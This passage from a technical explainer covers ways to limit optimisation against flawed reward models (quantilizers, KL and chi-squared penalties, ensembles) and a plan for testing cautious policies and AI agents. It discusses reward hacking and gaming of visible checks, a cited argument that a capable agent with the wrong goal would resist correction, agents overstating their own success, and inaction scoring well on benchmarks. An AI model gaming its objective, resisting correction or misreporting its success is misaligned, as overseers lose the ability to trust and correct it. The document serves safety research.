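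If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee scores higher than the quantilizer. To keep the guarantee, a rule can't pick any action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base does, because all the hidden harm could lie in that action. The quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows. Best-of-n scores almost as high. For example, best-of-100 never picks an answer more than 100 times as often as the base does, so it has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. If scores are normally distributed, its average is 2.51 standard deviations above the base's, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

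The value of $q$ that gives the best guarantee depends on how much harm the base does. Suppose scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the base's average hidden harm is 0.01 on the same scale.

| $q$ | Average score | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the base) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
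| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | **1.93** |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guaranteed value rises and falls like Gao and colleagues' curve, but the designer can calculate it before optimising anything.

#### Several decisions in a row

The guarantee weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires five particular actions in a row. With $q = 0.1$, each can become ten times as likely, so the sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. A base rate of one in a million then becomes one in ten. If any one of the actions would cause the disaster by itself, the factor is only about ten.

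A designer can avoid the multiplication by ranking whole plans and applying $q$ once. With $q = 0.1$, the probability of the disaster is then at most 1 in 100,000 per plan. But this requires a base distribution over whole plans and many samples from it.

#### Objections and replies

A quantilizer's usefulness is limited by its base. Records of human behaviour may not cover the situations in which the agent will act, and a model trained to imitate people may make mistakes that people don't. The agent also can't find plans that are extremely rare in the base unless $q$ is so small that the guarantee is worthless. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, for example, $q$ would have to be about one in a billion. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where doing somewhat better than a competent person is enough.

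Another objection is that quantilization assumes the objective leaves out only harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other cases. If the missing part of the objective can be arbitrarily good but only slightly bad, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because great benefits from some of the base's actions could offset great harm from others, and the quantilizer might pick only the harmful ones.

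Carey's experiments also gave mixed results. He recorded people playing three simple games or used existing recordings, then trained agents with a faulty objective. One agent, for example, had to make a simulated robot hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty objective in all three games, and quantilizers beat it each time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game in which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers only approximated the ideal distribution, since they learned it from a limited number of recordings.

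An agent that settles for good enough might delegate its task to an optimiser, whose result would easily be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if delegation is rare in its base distribution. The designer's incentive to lower $q$ is harder to deal with. In the table, lowering $q$ from 0.03 to 0.001 raises the visible score by almost half, and the extra harm may not appear for years. A designer can at least derive $q$ from a stated tolerance for harm, so that anyone who lowers it must openly accept more risk.

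Quantilizing a single answer is easy, since one can draw 1,000 answers from the base distribution and pick one at random from the top ten. Training an agent to quantilize is much harder, and a discussion in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

### Why a KL penalty is weaker than it looks

RLHF usually limits optimisation by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

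A limit on KL divergence restricts the average change in log-probability, not the largest change in probability, so it can let a rare action become common. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. The *chi-squared divergence* is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2$ over the base's answers, where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the new and base probabilities of an answer.

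| Limit on the policy | Highest possible rate of a disaster that the base causes once in a million times |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely as in the base | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 49.5 | 1% |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 | 38% |

A policy will only approach these rates if the disastrous action scores highly. But this is the case that the limit exists to handle.

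Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a policy copies the base except that a share $c/t$ of its answers have false scores above $t$. Its average score rises by about $c$ or more. If the base produces such answers with probability $p_t$, the KL divergence is roughly

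$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail such as $p_t = 1/t^2$, this KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. For $c = 10$ and $t$ equal to a million, it is less than 0.0002. With a light tail such as $p_t = e^{-t}$, it is about 10 for the same $c$ and $t$. Under a heavy tail, the agent can therefore achieve any score with almost no KL divergence, while changing only a tiny share of its answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but in their theorem the true value merely ends up no better than the base's.

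The conclusion reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, if true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises it without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Raising the probability of the best text they found to 1% would take more than 13 units of KL divergence and increase the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect errors to depend on true quality in practice. Capping the reward rules out infinite scores but doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation.

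### Chi-squared pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. With estimated reward $\hat r(y)$ for answer $y$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policies under the two penalties are

$$\pi_{\text{KL}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\chi^2}(y) = \pi_0(y)\max\!\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

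where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an answer grows exponentially with its score under the KL penalty, but only linearly under the chi-squared penalty.

For example, suppose half the base policy's answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the reward model scores them correctly, except that one answer in a million is worthless but scores 20. Set $\beta = 1$. Without the misscored answer, the KL policy would give an answer worth 1 73% of the time, and the chi-squared policy 75%. With the misscored answer, the KL policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time, and the chi-squared policy gives it about one time in 49,000.

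Huang and colleagues apply the penalty when the model answers, without retraining it. They sample many answers from the base and accept each with a probability that reproduces $\pi_{\chi^2}$. The regret depends on two quantities: the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base's answers, $\varepsilon$, and the *coverage* $C$, the average of $\pi^\star/\pi_0$ over the answers of a good policy $\pi^\star$. A large $C$ means that the base rarely gives the answers that the good policy would. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are

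$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \ \frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{chi-squared, best } \beta:\ \ \varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best-of-n bound has a minimum of about 0.19 at around $n = 160$. By $n = 10{,}000$ it has reached 1 and guarantees nothing. The chi-squared bound is about 0.03 however many samples the agent draws. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the chi-squared bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

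On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while that of the chi-squared method did not fall. Best-of-n can still be good enough when someone knows the right $n$, especially if none of the good policy's answers is very rare under the base policy. The chi-squared method lets the designer increase the number of samples safely, but the designer still has to choose $\beta$, and the best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown.

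### Ensembles and worst-case rewards

A designer can also train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty where they disagree, as MOPO does with its world models. If each of five models independently overrates a bad answer 1% of the time, all five do so only once in ten billion. But if half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as human judges who prefer confident answers, the lowest score is still too high about 0.5% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

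*Reward-robust* learning optimises a policy for the worst case over a set of possible goals. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to goals that aren't simple sums of rewards, such as exploring as many states as possible. The designer specifies the set, usually a ball of chosen radius around the estimated goal. Training alternates between finding the worst goal in the set and improving the policy against it. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a policy that small changes can't improve. Their experiments, including one on safety training for a language model, support the predicted convergence, but convergence doesn't show that the true goal is in the set.

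Chi-squared pessimism follows from the same idea with a particular set of goals. Suppose the true reward could be any function whose root-mean-square error on the base's answers is at most $\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst case for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\pi/\pi_0\big],$$

and the chi-squared divergence is $\tfrac12(C_\pi - 1)$. The formula also limits the shortfall of a quantilizer to $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, because its $C_\pi$ is $1/q$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $q = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.1.

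### Does optimisation need a principled limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation because they can't locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search for the best parameters is imperfect.
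2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developer wants.
3. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on whether extreme values of the discrepancy are more common than extreme values of the true goal. If they are sufficiently more common, further optimisation makes the true outcome worse. Nobody can measure these tails, because nobody can write down the true goal.
4. A capable agent with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction, so passing the breaking point could mean an irreversible loss of control.

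They suggest stopping the optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

The premises about imperfect training and imperfect objectives are hard to dispute, though they don't show that the errors are large. Early stopping, one of the proposed remedies, even increases the error from an imperfect search. The step about tails is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results behind it cover specific families of distributions, and they call the harmful case a plausible default. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. A decline past the peak also doesn't mean that the model is worse than it was at the start. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the model falls below its starting point only after four times the KL divergence of the peak.

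Not knowing the breaking point in advance also matters less if developers can detect it in time, by having people judge fresh answers as optimisation proceeds and stopping when their ratings fall. This works for gradual, reversible failures, such as answers that become too long, but not if the harm is rare, appears only after deployment or comes from answers that mislead the judges. The argument for setting a limit in advance is therefore strongest for agents that can do irreversible damage, and much weaker for a chatbot's writing style.

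*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It considers an agent that knows its environment well and optimises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. It assumes, roughly, that random behaviour is harmless but that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous. For example, a program acting at random is unlikely to damage an electricity grid, but a highly capable one with the wrong goal could. Under these conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make the objective safe, so avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capabilities. The paper also proves that an agent limited to the right degree still produces valuable results.

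The main gap in Maier and colleagues' argument is that they don't specify where the limit should be. If the breaking point can't be located, neither can a safety margin before it, so the limit has to be based on something else that the designer can measure.

### What could set the limit

**The base's safety record** is the most direct option when the base is a group of people or an existing system. If the base has made 3 million comparable decisions without a disaster, its disaster rate is below about one in a million with 95% confidence. If the new agent will make 1,000 decisions and the designer accepts a 1% chance of disaster overall, the acceptable chance per decision is one in 100,000, so $q$ should be at least 0.1. This calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about tails or the true goal, but it does require that the new decisions resemble the old ones and that a disaster doesn't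 build up over several decisions.

**The reward model's measured error** gives a limit through $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$. A designer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by having people score a random sample of the base's answers, but the sample can easily miss rare, extreme errors. One answer in a million with an error of 20 is enough to make $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.02, yet a sample of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including such an answer. The designer should therefore also search for answers that fool the reward model, as Kwa and colleagues did.

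**The amount of preference data** can help determine when to stop optimising. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the stopping point is near $K = \log(pM)$, because further optimisation can't bring much benefit. But $p$ is hard to estimate for a real task, and the rule concerns average quality, so it can't show that a rare disaster is acceptably unlikely.

When more than one of these limits applies, the designer should use the strictest and enforce it as a cap on how much more likely any action can become, because a KL budget alone doesn't tightly limit the probability of rare disasters. Fresh human judgements can justify stopping earlier, but good ratings on ordinary answers don't justify exceeding a limit meant to prevent rare harm. If an agent can act irreversibly and has no base policy with a relevant record, none of these calculations gives a defensible number. The designer can instead restrict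 what the agent can do or require approval for irreversible actions.

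## Testing whether the caution works and what it costs

A cautious policy is worth using only if it outperforms the ordinary policy in worlds that could plausibly occur, by enough to justify the performance it loses when the model is right. A third party should run the tests from written instructions, because a designer who left an error out of the uncertainty set will probably leave it out of the tests too. The testers need frozen copies of both policies, the nominal model, the uncertainty set and the designer's written prediction of how well each policy will do.

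### The test plan

1. Fix the policy that is optimal in the nominal model as the baseline. Give it the same sensors, action limits and computing time as the cautious policy. Check that it really is close to optimal in its own model, for example by searching ten times longer, because a weak baseline makes any alternative look good.

2. Run both policies in the nominal model and record how much the cautious one loses. Expose both to the same random disturbances. If this gives their scores a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

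3. Move the real system's parameters away from the model, one at a time and in both directions, and plot both policies' scores. On a robot arm, testers can add weight to the gripper, scale the motor commands or delay the camera images. If such changes are dangerous, they can use a simulator more faithful than the planning model. Plotting the score of a policy designed for each setting shows the regret as well.

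4. Search the uncertainty set for the combination of errors that hurts the cautious policy most, then do the same for the baseline.

5. Test errors that the set leaves out. The testers should choose these themselves and not tell the designer in advance.

6. Test worlds that are better than the model expects, with lighter loads or faster sensors. Excess caution shows up here, as it did when the untried slot machine was the better one.

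7. Log the predicted and achieved value for every run, which gives the shortfall in each condition.

### A worked sweep: the gambler's problem

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) tested robust planning on a simple betting game in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. A gambler starts with 5 units of money and tries to reach 10 before going broke. The gambler can bet any whole number of units up to their current total, and wins the amount bet with probability $p$. The agent plans with $p$ equal to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and then plays with other values of $p$.

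The game is small enough to solve exactly. Staking all 5 units at once succeeds with probability $p$. Betting one unit at a time succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^5}.$$

The single bet is the best possible policy when $p$ is below one half, and one-unit bets are the best when it is above.

| True win probability | One bet of 5 units | One-unit bets |
|---|---|---|
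| 0.2 | **20%** | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | **30%** | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | **40%** | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | **88%** |
| 0.7 | 70% | **98.6%** |
| 0.8 | 80% | **99.9%** |

An agent that plans with a probability of 0.6 should therefore make small bets and expect to succeed 88% of the time. If the true probability is 0.4, it succeeds only 12% of the time, which is 77 points below its prediction and gives a regret of 28 points. An agent that plans with 0.4 should stake everything at once. If the true probability is 0.6, it does 20 points better than it predicted but still has a regret of 28 points. An agent that plans with 0.8 should also make small bets. If the true probability is 0.6, it falls about 12 points short of its prediction but has no regret, because small bets are still the best choice.

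Suppose the uncertainty set for the probability of winning each bet runs from 0.4 to 0.8. Both policies do worst at 0.4, where the single large bet succeeds more often than small bets, so the large bet is the cautious policy even though it looks reckless. It succeeds 28 percentage points less often than small bets if the true probability is 0.6, and 28 points more often if it is 0.4. If those are the only two possibilities, caution is worthwhile only when 0.4 is more likely.

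An error outside the set can matter as much, and a sweep over $p$ would never reveal it. Suppose the casino has a 5% chance of closing for good before each bet. With $p = 0.6$, small bets now succeed 40% of the time instead of 88%, because the game takes about 19 bets on average when nothing interrupts it. The single bet's success rate drops only from 60% to 57%.

#### What the published experiment found

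Dam and colleagues tested *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state. They compared a standard version with three robust ones, using 100 random seeds and 2,000 planning simulations. They report that when the standard planner's model set the win probability at 0.5 or higher, it staked everything on one bet and did badly if the true probability was lower. The robust planners made a series of smaller bets and performed more consistently.

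The exact probabilities don't support this explanation. When $p$ is below one half, one-unit bets do worse than the single bet, so small bets alone cannot explain an advantage there. The standard planner's single bet was also a poor choice in its own model. At $p = 0.6$ it wins 60% of the time, while small bets win 88%. Even with the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, which favours quick wins, small bets are worth about 0.74 and the single bet 0.6. The standard planner's policy was therefore not optimal for $p = 0.6$ or $0.8$, and the comparison mixes the effect of robustness with the quality of the search.

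In another test, Dam and colleagues planned with an assumed probability of 0.6 and varied the size of the uncertainty set from 0.1 to 0.9. Agents with small sets did better when the true probability was 0.6 or more, and agents with large sets did better when it was lower. This is what we would expect if larger sets made the agents bet more boldly, but Dam and colleagues describe the opposite effect.

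The other main test, Frozen Lake, has the same problem. An agent crosses a 4×4 grid with holes in it, and each move has some chance of slipping. When the planners correctly assumed a slip probability of 0.3, the standard one succeeded 10% of the time and the best robust one 35%. But a standard planner that wrongly assumed no slipping succeeded 71% of the time in the same world. Both planners had missed much better policies, so we can't infer much about the value of robustness from the robust planner's 25-point lead. Robust planning also had a large regret when slipping was less likely than assumed. With a true slip probability of 0.1, the best robust planner that had assumed 0.3 succeeded 58% of the time, while planners that had assumed no slipping succeeded every time.

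### What each test can prove

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in the nominal model | The cost of caution if the model is right | Whether the model is right |
| Parameter sweep | Which policy is better at each tested setting | Errors in several parameters at once |
| Worst-case search | That a particular failure exists | Failures that the search missed |
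| Upper bound from analysis | That no error in the set causes more than a given loss | Errors outside the set |
| Random trials | A limit on the failure rate in conditions like those sampled | The failure rate in other conditions |

A worst-case search that finds no failures may have been too short or covered the wrong cases. Analysis can rule failures out. For a linear controller, an upper bound on the structured singular value can exclude instability for every error in the set, as a gain margin does for a single actuator. In the betting game, both policies' chances rise with $p$, so each policy's worst case is provably at the lowest $p$ in the set, and no search is necessary. Large neural networks rarely have structure that allows such proofs, so testers must usually rely mainly on trials.

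The number of trials limits what they can show. If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, it completes $n$ runs without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 runs produce no failures, testers can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1%. Claiming at most 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in $n$ runs raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. Showing that caution helps can take even more runs. To detect a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% with 80% power, testers need about 430 runs of each policy, or fewer if testing both under the same disturbances makes the comparison more precise.

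The runs must also be independent. If testers train a policy five times and run each copy for 20 episodes, 100 episodes without a failure suggest a failure rate below 3% for those five copies. But for estimating how often training produces a bad policy, the sample is only five, and the upper limit is 45%. Points that a worst-case search visits don't count towards $n$ either, because the search doesn't choose them at random.

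### Robustness benchmarks

Researchers have built standard tests for robust reinforcement learning. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) has six simulated control tasks and two types of uncertainty set. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has more than 60 tasks, including some with robot arms, humanoids and teams of agents. Testers can disturb what the agent observes, what it does or how the environment responds. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, can change the robot or its surroundings, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. In one experiment, a language model that chose false observations for a simulated four-legged robot reduced its performance more than uniform random noise did, which suggests that random noise alone is too weak a test.

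*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods. Its main experiments covered 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance. Robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups did worse as the disturbances grew. The error a method targets did not reliably predict which errors it handled best. When several disturbances occurred together, even the strongest methods scored less than half as much as in the undisturbed task, so varying one parameter at a time gives overly optimistic results.

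They also found that a policy can score highly and still behave dangerously. Two policies for opening a drawer both scored 99.6%, but one exceeded its limit on joint strain in every episode, while the other stayed within it in 84% of episodes. Testers should record safety violations separately from the score.

These benchmarks are useful for choosing a method but not for certifying a particular system. Robust Gymnasium doesn't support every disturbance on every task, and its main results usually measure performance in the disturbed environment tested rather than the worst case over a set of environments. Chen and colleagues used five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition, too few to detect rare failures. The code for both is public, so developers can tune their agents on the test disturbances. Both benchmarks mostly cover simulated control and robotics, and provide little evidence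 about agents that edit files or answer customers.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents on two benchmarks, one of everyday computer tasks and one of customer service. They reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with probability 0.2 and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Most agents coped well with tool failures and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning the same. The robustness score is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The cap hides any case where an agent succeeds more often under the changed conditions, so testers following the plan should report both success rates.

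### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A language-model agent often has no explicit model that predicts a value, but testers can ask it how likely it is to succeed and compare the answer with the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with three models on 100 programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote a solution, then another copy reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether a forecasting model they had built would beat the historical average over the next 360 months of simulated data.

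| Study | Agent | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents* | Opus | 59% | 41% |
| | Sol | 69% | 48% |
| | Terra | 66% | 35% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

The forecasting figures cover only models the agent had judged successful, so selection probably explains part of the gap, as in the optimizer's curse.

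Newer models still overestimate themselves on long tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. Every model overestimated its hidden score, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time. Still, using the agent's forecasts to choose among eight attempts achieved 41% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given.

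Overconfidence also affects decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models learned to decline more contracts after failing. A designer who sees an agent take bad risks should therefore check its forecasts before trying to make it more risk-averse.

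The errors don't always run in this direction. In *rTaste* (2026), agents forecast the outcomes of research experiments they had designed. Four models were overconfident, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities below the actual rates. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that agents usually overestimate how long tasks will take, by a factor of about three for GPT-5.6 Sol. A correction measured on one kind of forecast may be wrong for another.

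Better forecasts are possible. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed solutions given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad solutions about equally, so rescaling past forecasts would have worked better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent's confidence on the eventual outcomes of its tasks gives a more reliable early warning of failure. Testers should check whether forecasts are right on average and whether they are higher for successes than for failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had improved on the first measure but not consistently on the second.

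### How the tests can mislead

#### Tuning on the test

A designer who adjusts a policy until it passes a fixed set of disturbances learns little about how it will handle others. In Cole and colleagues' study, agents scored 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones. The agents' own forecasts allowed for a gap of only 5.5 points. One software solution in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. More checking on the same cases didn't help. Agents that got another hour and an instruction to validate each change scored no better than those with a neutral instruction.

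The average gap was about 11 points on tasks where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, and about 24 where they differed by design. Testers should therefore hold out whole types of disturbance, such as delays, as well as new values of the familiar types.

#### Reporting only the worst case

If testers of the betting game reported only the result at $p = 0.4$, the single large bet would look more than three times as good as small bets, and the report would omit the 28 points that the large bet loses at 0.6. An average alone can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks and judges. Testers should publish the whole sweep and mark the nominal, average and worst results on it.

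#### Mistaking inaction for robustness

An agent that does nothing is unaffected by most disturbances, so it can achieve a perfect robustness ratio if it passes any tasks at all. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes five of 115 retail tasks. Testers should run a do-nothing agent in every condition and report how far each policy beats it. They should also count how often the cautious policy stops or asks for help, since people then have to do the work.

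### Example acceptance criteria

The table gives example criteria for a robot that moves parcels in a warehouse. The robot's score is the percentage of parcels delivered on time, and a dangerous failure means entering an area reserved for people. The testers and the designer should agree on the thresholds before the first run.

| Test | Criterion for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A search ten times longer improves the nominal policy by less than 1 point in its own model |
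| Cost of caution | The cautious policy scores at most 1 point less in the nominal model |
| Benefit | It scores at least 10 points more, on average, in the worlds it is meant to handle |
| Random trials | No dangerous failure in 3,000 independent runs across the uncertainty set |
| Worst-case search | No dangerous failure in 10,000 simulated attempts, and no score below 50 |
| Errors outside the set | A score of at least 60, or a safe stop, under each of ten errors that the testers choose |
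| Better worlds | A score within 5 points of a policy designed for each world |
| Predictions | An average error of at most 3 points, with 75–85% of results inside the 80% ranges over 300 runs |
| Inaction | A score at least 50 points above a robot that stays still, and requests for help in at most 5% of normal runs |

The criteria for loss and gain should be set together. If caution gains 10 points in the worlds it protects against and loses 1 point in the others, it is worthwhile when the worlds it protects against have a combined probability above about 9%. A designer who considers them less likely should require a smaller loss or a larger gain.

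A robot whose true rate of dangerous failure is 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the random trials. One that is ten times safer still fails them about a quarter of the time, so the designer should aim for a rate well below the limit. If a dangerous failure occurs, the designer may fix the cause, but the count then restarts from zero with fresh conditions.

Trials alone cannot show that a system meets much stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule, testing for this would require 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. For the parcel robot, a physical barrier that keeps it out of the reserved area would be easier to verify than a failure rate that low.
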